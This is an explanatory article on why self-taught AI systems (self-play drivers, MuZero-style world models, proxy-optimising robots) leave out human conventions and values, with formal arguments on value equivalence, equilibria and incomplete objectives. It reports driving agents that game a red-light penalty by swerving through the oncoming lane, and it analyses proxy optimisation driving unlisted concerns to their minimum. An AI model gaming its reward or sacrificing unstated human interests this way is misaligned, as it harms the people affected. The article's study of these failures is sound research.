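# How self-taught AI systems come to leave out human priorities, values and conventions

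## What it means for a system to learn only from its own data

Some AI systems learn mainly from data they generate themselves. They play games against copies of themselves, drive around simulated cities, train on text they have written, or see only the results of their earlier decisions. A system's own data is whatever its actions, simulations or outputs produce, as opposed to records of what people did, said or judged. A system that learns this way can become very good at its task and still omit things people care about, or develop habits that no person shares.

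In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that a driving agent whose only goal is to arrive safely could end up driving backwards, sideways or against the traffic on the wrong side of the road, because nothing in that goal rules it out. If every car in the simulator runs the same program, they can all keep to the wrong side without crashing, and each earns the full reward. The trouble starts when such a car meets a human driver. Cornelisse and colleagues raise this as a possibility and did not measure it. The agents they trained on a bare goal of this kind had a milder fault, which was a readiness to drive through narrow gaps. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) did observe a simple version of the wrong-side outcome in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. They trained groups of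 ten agents to reach goals on a small grid of roads, and separate training runs settled on different sides of the road. The agents did well with the partners they had trained with and worse with agents from a run that had settled on the other side.

### The basic terms

A reward is a number that the training program gives an agent based on the outcome. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent by trial and error so that it collects more reward. In the simulator of Cornelisse and colleagues, the reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. A reward like this, which covers only part of what people want from a driver, is a proxy objective.

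The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. Mathematically, it is a function from observations to actions (or to probabilities of actions), and in practice it is usually a neural network. A world model is what the system has learned about how its environment behaves and responds to actions. Some systems have a separate component for this, while in others the knowledge is implicit in the policy. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of a health assistant whose world model predicts how a user's heart rate or sleep will change after the assistant recommends a gym.

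A representation is the set of internal variables in which a trained system encodes its situation, and it can differ from the input. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving agents that receive the position, size and speed of nearby objects but no label that separates pedestrians from vehicles. The network can learn to distinguish them by size and speed if doing so helps it earn reward. The list of inputs can't show whether it has done so, because that depends on its representation.

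In self-play, an agent trains with or against copies of itself. The copies improve as the agent does, so the task gets harder at a suitable pace without anyone designing a curriculum.

A convention is a choice among equally workable options that succeeds only because others make the same choice. *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020) gives the standard example: driving on the left is in practice no better or worse than driving on the right. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses the word slightly more broadly, for any feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough, once known, to let them coordinate, and allows that some conventions score higher than others. Lerer and Peysakhovich define a convention as one of several equilibria in a coordination game. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player gains by being the only one to change policy.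 Suppose two approaching cars each score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. If a left-keeping car from one group meets a right-keeping car from another, both score 0, although each policy always scored 1 within its own group. Self-play does not favour either equilibrium, so which one it reaches depends on chance differences in the starting point.

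Self-taught drivers do not always end up with private habits, because many rules of the road serve a purpose and agents can rediscover them. In *Emergent Road Rules*, agents that had to reach their destinations quickly without colliding, and that saw the world through noisy sensors, learned to follow lanes and use traffic lights. The limits on perception seem to matter, since optimising for traffic flow produced aggressive, unhuman driving when the agents had the full map and the exact state of every other car. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested cross-play, in which an agent is paired with partners it did not train with. Drivers from five independent training runs did about as well with one another as with their own copies. This suggests that each run need not invent its own conventions, though it does not show that the agents' conventions match those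 of people.

### Four ways of learning from own data

Self-play in a board game comes closest to learning with no human contribution. People still write the rules and define winning, but the rules of chess contain almost no information about how people play chess, let alone what else they care about.

An agent that acts in a simulator gets a good deal more from people, even if it never sees a recording of human driving. The simulator of Sisask and colleagues contains 436 km of lanes from a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, and connects lanes only where a car may legally go from one to the other. It marks each agent's route with waypoints, spaced according to the speed limit, and starts 90% of the agents facing the way their lane runs. The reward has eight terms, including penalties for crossing a red light, accelerating harder than 3 m/s² and heading against the direction of the lane. This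 setup includes much of Estonian traffic law. Cornelisse and colleagues kept their reward to the bare minimum described above, but their road layouts, starting positions and goals still came from logs of real traffic collected by the self-driving company Waymo. Both groups also used self-play, which is often combined with learning in a simulator.

The systems that train on their own outputs are mostly language models and theorem provers. The system writes many answers, a test selects the good ones, and the system then trains on those. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a program for formal mathematics from the AI company Google DeepMind. It began with around a hundred thousand proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. In such systems, the human contribution is large and comes at the start. A language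 model has typically been trained on an enormous body of human text (its pretraining) before it produces anything worth learning from. The worry is therefore less that these systems never learn human distinctions than that they gradually lose them.

A system may also learn only from the outcomes of its own decisions. For example, a bank's model might approve loans and then learn from who repays. People still shape this data, because applicants fill in the forms, borrowers repay or default, and someone at the bank decided what counts as default. But the model gets repayment data only for the applicants it approved, so it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid.

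Learning "only from its own data" is nearly always a matter of degree, so it is useful to ask which human-centred components remain in a given system. These are the parts of its training that carry information about people: human data, human feedback, a reward that reflects human concerns, or human partners. A single well-chosen penalty can carry much more of this information than a rulebook written entirely by people.

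### What can go missing

Narrowing occurs when a system fails to learn, or loses, distinctions that matter to people. Some of these distinctions concern priorities, meaning which features of the world matter at all. The Tartu map records stop signs and yield signs as one kind of line, and Sisask and colleagues deliberately treated every such line as a yield sign because yield signs are far more common in the city. Agents therefore could not learn from any amount of practice on that map that people treat the two signs differently, and in tests on other maps they regularly drove past stop signs when no other car was near.

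Values are different because they concern how outcomes rank against one another. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that self-play agents may drive much closer together than human nerves and reaction times would allow, because each agent's neighbours are copies of itself. Such an agent perceives distance accurately but has no reason to rank a comfortable gap above a tiny one, as long as the cars don't touch. Finally, an agent that perceives everything relevant and ranks every outcome as people do may still break a convention by driving on the wrong side of the road.

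A richer simulator can supply a missing feature, and a better reward can correct a ranking, but a system has to get a convention from people, whether by observing them, from their instructions or through a rule that somebody wrote into the simulator.

The fault can also take different forms inside the system. An agent that receives no label for pedestrians might never learn to distinguish people from other objects. It might learn the distinction, perhaps because people move less predictably than cars, but not use it when choosing actions, and so pass a person as closely as it would pass a bollard. Or it might group objects differently, for example by how soon they could cross its path, so that a running child is grouped with scooters and an adult standing at the kerb with lamp posts. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a given variable from a system's internal activations, should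 fail to detect the distinction in the first case and succeed in the second, where only a test of behaviour would reveal the fault. In the third case, it might succeed part of the time and give misleading results. All of this is hypothetical for the Tartu agents. The better of the two models hit one pedestrian in three sets of benchmark routes, and that pedestrian had appeared on the road close to the car.

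"Bias" here means a systematic departure from what people do or want that one can trace to what the data and the reward contained. It does not mean prejudice or a simple lack of skill or training. Sisask and colleagues found a clear example in a simulator that represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalises an agent for crossing it. Some agents avoided the penalty by driving around the end of the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team inspected; most of the rest came from a mismatch between the training penalty and the benchmark's definition of a violation. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play driving system, committed very few violations, even though it treated traffic lights very similarly, as far as Sisask and colleagues could tell. A gap in the reward therefore makes such behaviour possible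 but not certain.

### From AlphaGo to the "Era of Experience"

DeepMind built the best-known series of self-taught systems, removing human input in stages. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped the human games and learned from self-play alone. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. MuZero (2019) had no access to the rules when planning, so it learned a world model from play and searched for good moves within it, though like the earlier systems it still relied on the game's score.

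None of these programs needed to know how people play, because the games they learned have a mathematical guarantee. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play that fully converges yields a strategy that no opponent can exploit, whatever that opponent's habits. The guarantee fails for tasks like driving, where success depends on fitting in with others. In Go and chess, departures from human practice often turned out to be improvements, as judged by the results of games rather than by human opinion. Silver and Sutton note that AlphaZero found fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play both games.

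In "Era of Experience" (April 2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, generalise from such cases. They argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities but is unlikely to surpass them across many important topics, and that the best sources of human data have run out or soon will. Experience does not run out in the same way, because an agent keeps generating new material at its own level as it gets stronger. They predict that there will eventually be far more experience data than human data. They also argue that if experts score an agent's proposals before anyone has tried them, the agent cannot discover strategies that the experts underrate.

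Their other objection is that human data contains human errors. They suggest that an agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. Without a similar grounding in the world, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

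This argument is serious, and it is strongest where the world can correct a mistake. Dropping an object can expose a false theory of falling bodies, but a car cannot learn from such experiments which side of the road Estonians drive on. It needs contact with Estonians or with something they wrote. Silver and Sutton do not propose to exclude people, and they note that a dog learns entirely from experience, though much of that experience involves humans. A user's report of a tasty cake or a bad headache would count as experience for their agents, and Silver and Sutton sketch a reward that users could adjust as learning continues. They also concede that moving away from human data and human modes of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

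Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea through Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. DeepMind confirmed his departure to Fortune (2026) in January. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round in April, which valued it at $5.1 billion after the investment and was Europe's largest ever at that stage, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, its law firm. The company says it aims to build a "superlearner that discovers all knowledge from its own experience". Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia, one of the two lead investors, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that this knowledge is to range from elementary motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. That plan is more radical than AlphaProof, which started from a hundred thousand human proofs. Even a superlearner that had never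 read human text would still depend on somebody's choice of what to reward, because a system of this type learns to maximise a reward set by the person training it, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*.

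## Theory: what a learner's own data and rewards leave undetermined

A system that learns from its own experience corrects a mistake only if the mistake lowers its reward or conflicts with something it observes. Some mistakes do neither, however long training runs. For world models, a result known as value equivalence describes how many such mistakes a system can make without performing worse. Self-play can also miss human conventions, because a game can have many equilibria and nothing in self-play singles out the one that people use.

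### When two world models give the same answers

The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that an agent following the policy can expect from that state onwards. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step of delay. To compute values, one can start with any guess v, which assigns a number to each state, and improve it with the Bellman update:

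(Tv)(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, r(s,a) is the expected reward for doing so, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The update replaces the old estimate of the value of s with the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted old estimate for the next state. Repeating it converges to the policy's true values from any starting estimate. An agent that does not know r and p can learn estimates of them, which together form its world model, and use those in the update.

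Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that models should be distinguished only by how they behave with the policies and functions the agent will use. Let Π be a set of policies and V a set of functions that assign numbers to states. Two models are value equivalent with respect to Π and V if the Bellman update gives the same result under both models, at every state, for every policy in Π and every function in V. An agent that uses only those policies and functions will plan identically with either model.

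*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of a maze with one goal and no randomness. The best achievable value of a square is γ to the power d, where d is the number of steps to the goal. If two squares are both six steps away, a model that confuses them when it predicts where a move leads still gets the value of the move right.

Each policy or function added to the two sets is another test a model must pass, so the class of acceptable models can only shrink. If the sets contain every possible policy and function, only the true model passes. A real agent is far from that limit because the functions it uses come from its own reward.

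### A fact that no value depends on

Now split the state into two parts, x and h, where h is something that people care about and the task does not. Suppose a delivery robot takes a short cut through a garden. Its position and the parcel's make up x, and h is the condition of a flower bed on the way. The robot's driving may determine exactly what happens to the flowers. But its wheels roll over the bed equally well whether the flowers are standing or crushed, and the reward pays only for deliveries, so h affects neither the reward nor what happens to x. The transition probabilities then factor into two parts:

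p(x′,h′|x,h,a) = p(x′|x,a) · q(h′|x,h,a,x′)

Everything there is to know about the fate of the flowers is in q. Take a policy that ignores h as well, and start from the guess v = 0. The first Bellman update gives the expected immediate reward, which depends on x alone. Whenever the current guess depends on x alone, the next update is

(Tv)(x,h) = Σₐ π(a|x) [ r(x,a) + γ Σₓ′ p(x′|x,a) v(x′) Σₕ′ q(h′|x,h,a,x′) ]

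The last sum adds up the probabilities of everything that could happen to the flowers, so it equals 1 whatever q is. It therefore drops out, and the result again depends only on x. By induction, the same is true of every later update and of the value function they converge to. Replacing q with any other model, such as one in which crushed flowers spring back up, would not change any update.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and suppose that crossing the flower bed always crushes the flowers. The doorstep beyond the bed has value 1 whether or not the flowers survive. The value of crossing is then 0.9 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 1) = 0.9 under the true model and 0.9 × (0 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 0.9 under a false model in which the flowers always survive. A gardener might instead value the robot's arrival at 1 with the flowers intact and at 0.2 with the flowers crushed. With the gardener's values, the true model gives 0.18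 and the false model still gives 0.9. A value function that depends on h, the state of the flowers, therefore makes the error easy to detect, but a reward that leaves out the flowers never produces such a function.

The derivation works only if the policy ignores h. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) shows why this assumption is needed. If the policy reacts to something irrelevant to the task, two states can differ in value even when they agree in everything relevant. For example, a robot that waited at the gate whenever the flowers were in bloom would deliver later in spring, and a model that was wrong about the flowers would mispredict the delay. This exception does little to help the gardener, because waiting earns the robot nothing and training therefore gives it no reason to keep such a policy. A considerate policy also has to react to h, so a model without h cannot evaluate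 it.

### Counting what stays free

A small example shows how much the rewards leave undetermined. Suppose an agent knows the rewards in a world with 10 states and 2 actions. For each of the 20 state-action pairs, the model needs a probability for each of the 10 possible next states. These must sum to one, so 9 of them are free, which makes 20 × 9 = 180 free numbers in all. Requiring the right update for one policy and one value function adds at most 10 equations, one per state, so at least 170 numbers remain free.

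Grimm and colleagues prove a general upper bound for m policies and k functions, provided that no policy or function is redundant. With S states and A actions, the remaining dimension is at most S × (S × A − m × k). In the example, this is 10 × (20 − 1) = 190, which is more than the original 180 numbers. The bound is loose here because it leaves out the requirement that probabilities sum to one. It still shows how policies and functions combine. With one policy for each action, every new function tests the predicted effects of both actions.

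A function that is a weighted sum of functions already in the set adds no new test, as Grimm and colleagues also prove. This matters for the garden, because adding up functions that ignore the flowers only ever gives another function that ignores the flowers. Suppose the 10 states are 5 robot positions, each with the flowers either standing or crushed. Test a model on every policy and on every function of position. For each combination of state and action, the tests fix the probabilities of the 5 next positions, which takes 4 numbers. They leave open how each position's probability divides between standing and crushed flowers, which takes 5. So 20 × 5 = 100 of the 180 numbers stay free, and they are exactly the numbers that describe the flowers. A thousand more delivery tasks would not pin down any of them. (These counts assume that every transition has some chance of happening. Where some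 are impossible, fewer numbers are free.)

### Proper value equivalence and MuZero

Under the definition so far, a model must get every single update right. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes this requirement. A model is proper value equivalent with respect to a set of policies if it gives each of those policies the correct value function, whatever the intermediate estimates are. This still leaves many acceptable models, even when the set contains every possible policy. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gets the values of all deterministic policies right, the best policy according to the model is also the best in the real environment, so any of these models is good enough for perfect planning.

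The same paper contains a general version of the flower-bed argument. Suppose the state splits into x and y, and the values of all the policies in question depend only on x. A model can then fix y permanently at any one value and still get every policy's value right, so there is one such model for each possible value of y. Grimm and colleagues have harmless examples in mind, such as the background of an image, and treat this freedom to ignore y as an advantage. But the mathematics also allows a model to leave out the fright of a pedestrian who has just jumped out of the way, if that fright changes neither the reward nor what follows for the task.

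One experiment used a simple grid world of four connected rooms. In a model drawn at random from the acceptable class, an agent following the best policy often moved diagonally, which the real grid does not allow. The errors balanced out so that every policy kept its correct value.

All this bears on practice because of MuZero, whose training checks the rewards and values that its world model predicts along a sequence of actions. The training does not require the model to reconstruct what the agent saw, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out. For a slightly simplified form of MuZero's loss (the error that training reduces), Grimm and colleagues derive the inequality

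C × (MuZero's average loss) ≥ (error in proper value equivalence)²

where C is a positive constant. Driving the loss down therefore drives down the error on the right. The proof needs an assumption about how smoothly value errors spread over states, and the error on the right concerns a single policy, the one that generated the data, averaged over the states that this policy visits. The guarantee of perfect planning, by contrast, needs all deterministic policies. When Grimm and colleagues made MuZero's model predict the values of earlier policies too, its median score across 57 Atari games improved slightly, which fits the theory, and researchers have since measured how well MuZero's model evaluates policies other than its own.

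### Why a model may keep the fact anyway

A value-equivalent model can leave out h but does not have to, because the acceptable class always includes the true model if the system can represent it. Which model in the class the system learns depends on the rest of its training, and three considerations favor different outcomes.

Most things that people care about have some effect on a task. Letcher and colleagues show how much a model can learn through indirect effects. They studied agents that learn only values, with no separate world model, and developed a method for recovering the transition probabilities those values imply. In a finite world without randomness, the values for a single generic goal uniquely identify the transitions. If there is randomness, the goals have to span the whole state space, although fewer goals are often enough in practice. When a simulated arm had trained on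 only four goals, all about position, the recovered model was also accurate about velocity, and a policy trained entirely inside that model came close to the best possible performance on velocity goals.

This is a point in favour of self-taught systems. It works because velocity determines where the arm will be a moment later, so velocity belongs to x in the terms used above. The result does not help with h. The proof for worlds without randomness requires that any two states differ, for at least one goal, in their reward plus discounted future value. Two gardens that differ only in their flowers do not meet this condition unless one of the goals involves flowers. Many human concerns probably fall between these extremes. A passenger's discomfort has no immediate effect on a taxi's route, but it may affect bookings over months. Whether a system learns about the discomfort depends on how much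 it affects reward and how far ahead the system looks.

Second, what a model represents depends on what else it has to predict. Many world models are trained to reconstruct whole observations, and having to redraw the garden encourages a model to represent the flowers. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested this in artificial environments with an agent similar to DreamerV3, which learns by reconstruction and by predicting rewards and values. Reconstruction did preserve variables that were visible in every frame, but visibility was not always enough. In one set of tests, a large and highly variable distractor dominated the image. A linear probe on the image itself could still account for about 85% of the variation in the four task variables (an R² of about 0.85). On the model's internal state, the R² was only 0.10 when the model also learned to predict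 a single value, and 0.765 when it learned to predict all four variables. As the number of independent predictions rose from one to four, each added prediction led the model to represent exactly one more variable.

In a separate, more exploratory test, Vakalis trained a model only to predict the next item in a sequence. The model did not learn a hidden regularity that accounted for about 0.3% of its total error, although the same model learned it when trained to predict that regularity directly. These tests used small synthetic worlds with known variables, so the numbers will not carry over to other systems. But the results suggest that a model trained to predict everything will learn a human concern mainly when that concern makes up a good part of what the model observes.

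Limited capacity, the third consideration, favours leaving h out. Grimm and colleagues compared two ways of training models of restricted size on data from randomly chosen actions. One trained the model to make the observed transitions as probable as possible, which spreads its capacity over everything that happens. The other trained it to produce correct value updates. In the four-room grid and in a simple game of catching a falling object, the second method led to better policies at every size tested, and its advantage was particularly large when the model was most restricted. A designer with limited model capacity who cares only about reward should therefore prefer the model that leaves out the flowers. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for reaching goals using previously recorded data, builds on this idea, starting from the intuition that a predicted state need only have the same value as the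 state that really follows.

### Self-play and the choice among equilibria

An agent with a perfect world model and a reward that includes the flowers may still drive on the wrong side of the road, because the right side depends on what the other players do. The formal argument begins with games in which this problem does not arise.

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side wins the other loses. Let u(A,B) be the average amount the first player wins when the first player uses strategy A and the second uses B. Suppose that two separate training runs end in different equilibria, (A,B) and (A′,B′). Then

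u(A,B) ≥ u(A′,B) ≥ u(A′,B′) ≥ u(A,B′) ≥ u(A,B)

The first step holds because A is a best reply to B, so switching to A′ cannot gain anything. The second holds because B′ is the second player's best reply to A′, which in a zero-sum game keeps the first player's winnings as low as possible. The third and fourth steps repeat this reasoning with the two runs exchanged. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its quantities are equal. A therefore does exactly as well against B′, from the other run, as against B, and the pair of A and B′ is also an equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies in such games are interchangeable, so it does not matter which one self-play finds.

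How people play does not matter either, because B already holds A to the lowest score that any opponent can. A human opponent with strange habits can only leave A equally well off or better off. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) connects this guarantee with the success of self-play in chess, Go and poker. The guarantee covers only the result of the game, so if people also want the game to be instructive or fun, that wish is another h.

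The second and fourth steps of the chain rely on the players having opposed interests, and both fail when the players share an interest. For example, the two approaching cars score 1 only if they keep to the same side, so a left-keeper from one equilibrium and a right-keeper from the other both score 0 when they meet.

Chance determines which side self-play settles on. Let p be the probability that the current program keeps left. Since the other car runs the same program, keeping left earns p on average and keeping right earns 1 − p. If p is one half, neither choice is better. But if chance pushes p up to 0.51, keeping left earns slightly more, so training makes it more likely, which widens the gap until nearly every car keeps left. A push to 0.49 leads to the opposite outcome. More training makes the choice firmer but no more likely to match the side local people use. Swapping "left" and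 "right" throughout the complete record of a run that settled on the left would produce the record of an equally possible run with identical scores, so no analysis of such records could reveal which side people use.

Bakhtin and colleagues point out that in games involving cooperation, self-play does not guarantee good performance with people, even with infinite computing power and memory. There may be arbitrarily many workable conventions, of which people use only a few. For example, agents that learned to cooperate from scratch over an open communication channel would almost certainly not end up speaking English. In Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, an earlier self-play agent did very well among copies of itself and poorly among human-like players. Self-play has still produced strong players of six-player poker, where the argument for two-player zero-sum games does not apply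 but players have little to gain from cooperating.

The chance that an agent trained by self-play matches people on every convention falls quickly as the number of conventions grows. Suppose a task involves ten independent conventions, each with two equally good options, and self-play is equally likely to settle on either. The agent will match people on five of them on average. It will match on between three and seven about 89% of the time, and on all ten in about one of every 1,024 (2¹⁰) training runs. If each convention governs a tenth of all encounters, an agent that always succeeds with copies of itself will succeed with people about half the time. If a single mismatch makes the whole task fail, the agent will almost always fail with people. Two separately trained agents are just as unlikely to agree with each other on all ten conventions.

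Real conventions are rarely this independent. In a country that drives on the left, traffic also goes clockwise around roundabouts and drivers usually overtake on the right. If one choice settled all ten conventions, a self-taught agent would match people half the time. The options also aren't always equally good, and agents often rediscover rules that serve a purpose, as the simulated drivers did when they learned to keep to their lanes. But self-play may also find a convention that works better than the human one and still fail with people who haven't adopted it. If the ten conventions were independent and their options equally good, no amount of self-play could settle them, but only ten yes-or-no answers about what people do would be enough, provided somebody knew which questions to ask.

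### Situations the system never visits

Both arguments so far allow the system unlimited experience, but the system's own policy also limits what it experiences. Suppose that the agent in the world with 10 states and 2 actions always takes the first action. Half of the 180 free numbers describe what the second action would do, and the agent's data contains no information about those 90 numbers. This remains true even if the model predicts whole observations, has unlimited capacity and is tested on more value functions.

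Economists have studied what happens when a learner acts on such a model. Rawat explains the Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. In this equilibrium, the learner follows the policy that looks best given its beliefs, and it holds the beliefs that best fit the data from that policy. The measure of fit weights the error about each action by how often the learner takes that action, so errors about actions it never takes have zero weight. A learner can therefore settle permanently on a wrong model and a poor policy, because its data never contradicts either, no matter how much more of the same kind it collects.

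A bank that gets repayment data only for the loans it approves may never discover that it is wrongly refusing people. Suppose it earns 10 on each loan that is repaid and loses 90 on each default, so that lending is profitable if more than 90% of customers repay. In one district, 95% of applicants would repay, but the bank's model estimates 80%. The model therefore predicts an average loss of 10 per loan (10 × 0.8 − 90 × 0.2 = −10), when the true average is a gain of 5. The bank refuses everyone from the district, sees no repayments from there, and has no reason to change the estimate. If the model instead estimated 95% when the true rate was 80%, the bank would lend, lose money and discover the mistake. Learning from one's own decisions thus corrects undeserved trust much more reliably than undeserved distrust, and applicants who would have repaid go without loans.

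The usual remedy is exploration, or sometimes taking actions that do not look best. For example, the bank could lend to a few applicants from the district at random. How well this works depends on how much the learner explores. Rawat simulated a maze in which the only gap in a wall moves after 1,000 steps. Over the next 2,000 steps, agents with a small bonus for trying long-neglected actions reached the goal 9.6 times on average, compared with 9.8 times for agents without the bonus, a difference well within the noise across thirty runs. Exploration also only brings the system into new situations. A robot can explore the whole garden without learning what it does to the flowers if neither its rewards nor its predictions involve them.

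In self-play, the policy also determines how the other players behave, because they are copies of it. Once every simulated car keeps left, an agent almost never meets an oncoming car in its own lane, so it gets very little further practice at handling one. The first time it encounters a human driver who keeps right, it faces that situation with the wrong convention and little recent experience to draw on.

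## Theory: what follows when human concerns are missing from the model or the goal

If a delivery robot's world model leaves out the flowers in a garden, the robot harms them only where its route happens to cross the flower bed. But if the robot could also redesign the garden, and its goal covered only deliveries, it would have a reason to pave over all the flowers, because they take up space it could use for track. A more capable robot would do this more thoroughly.

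### Optimising part of what people want

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyzed when such an omission becomes disastrous. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, each represented by a number, and always prefer more of each. A robot receives a proxy objective that includes only J of these attributes, where J is less than L. Each attribute has a minimum value, and resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot keeps changing the world as long as it can improve the proxy.

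If this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

How much this harms people depends on how they value the attributes. Let a and b share a budget of 10, and let utility be ln(a) + ln(b). The best split is (5, 5), with a utility of 3.22. A robot that maximises a alone moves to (9.9, 0.1), where utility is about −0.01, and then to (9.999, 0.001), where it is about −4.6. The second move raises a, the proxy, by only 1% but lowers utility more than the first did. As b approaches zero, utility falls without limit.

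Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the same thing happens with every proxy that leaves something out, provided that two conditions hold. One is that for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. The other is that an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. Choose any level of utility, however low, and there is a floor low enough that the robot will eventually push utility down to that level, whatever optimisation method it uses. (The theorem assumes a utility function defined for all real numbers, which the logarithm is not, but the mechanism is the same.)

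Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition on feasible states to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is utility, C measures the resources in use and sᵢ is the amount of attribute i. If U and C are sums over the attributes, the condition holds whenever each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows and the resources needed for an extra unit never become negligible. In the example, the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b. At (9.9, 0.1), resources added to b raise utility at 99 times the rate of resources added to a, but the robot still moves resources from b to a.

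Changing either condition changes the result. If something prevents b from falling below 2, the robot stops at (8, 2), where utility is 2.77. That is lower than 3.22, but if the world started at (1, 9), where utility is 2.20, the robot leaves people better off. And if people regarded a and b as perfect substitutes, so that utility was simply a + b, moving the whole budget into a would leave their utility unchanged.

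Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only two of these. Whichever two they choose, the system eventually leaves them worse off than at the start. When the proxy consists of revenue and quality of engagement, which are the easiest to measure, the designers' utility rises, then levels off and drops.

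The theorem applies to any optimiser, but self-taught systems have fewer other constraints. A system that imitates people will tend to copy their habit of leaving some resources for b, even if nobody wrote b down, whereas one that learns from its own data is guided only by its goal.

### Why designers leave things out

Designers could in principle list all L attributes. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this task with writing a contract that covers every contingency. Economists and legal scholars have long considered that impossible in most cases, because the drafters cannot think of everything, further thought takes more effort than it seems worth, and some of what matters is too hard to describe or verify. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither party means it to apply if a hurricane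 destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable.

Incomplete contracts between people still work reasonably well because law and custom supply the missing terms. A pea farmer's contract, for example, does not need a clause about hurricanes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that can fill gaps as people do, by drawing on law and custom. Self-play in a bare simulator provides neither.

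### Two remedies and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to make the robot's instructions cover the whole state of the world by requiring it to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Suppose a starts at 2 and b at 5, with 3 units of the budget unused. A robot that must leave b unchanged can raise a to 5, which increases its score and people's utility by the same amount. However, the robot has to recognise b to leave it unchanged, and b may be missing from the proxy because nobody thought of it or could define it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that avoiding effects on a large and unknown set of attributes is hard.

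The second remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. This does not help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a lot of b for a tiny gain in a, so the only safe response is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from attributes left out of the proxy only to increase those in it. People then put in the proxy whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity. At (8, 2) that is b, so the robot moves resources from a to b, and people stop it near (5, 5). Each small step is an improvement as long as people know what they currently care about most, the robot moves slowly compared with how fast they react, and it does not hinder them from changing the goal. Combining both remedies reaches the best state, but requires both sets of assumptions and a smooth utility function with diminishing returns.

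A critic can also reject parts of the model behind the theorem. In the model, every attribute uses up resources and none supports another, whereas a real taxi company that neglects its passengers' comfort may lose bookings. The model's robot pursues one fixed goal to the limit, while real designers stop training, look at the results and start again. Laws and resistance from other people also keep many things from falling below a certain level. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) denies that human values form a utility function at all, because the mechanisms behind them evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different contexts. If so, the quantity that the theorem tracks does not exist. That would hardly help a designer, though, because no formula could then be a complete objective either. The theorem is best read as describing the direction in which an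 incomplete goal pushes a system. How far the system goes depends on those lower limits and on how soon someone intervenes.

### How much information a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to give an agent for its goal to be safe. Their results cover consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes however the agent achieves them. Most self-taught systems have objectives of this kind. In the driving simulator of Cornelisse and colleagues, for example, an agent receives +1 for reaching its destination. Training a system to imitate people scores its actions instead. Outcome-based goals are attractive because they can reward a system for curing cancer even when nobody knows how to do it.

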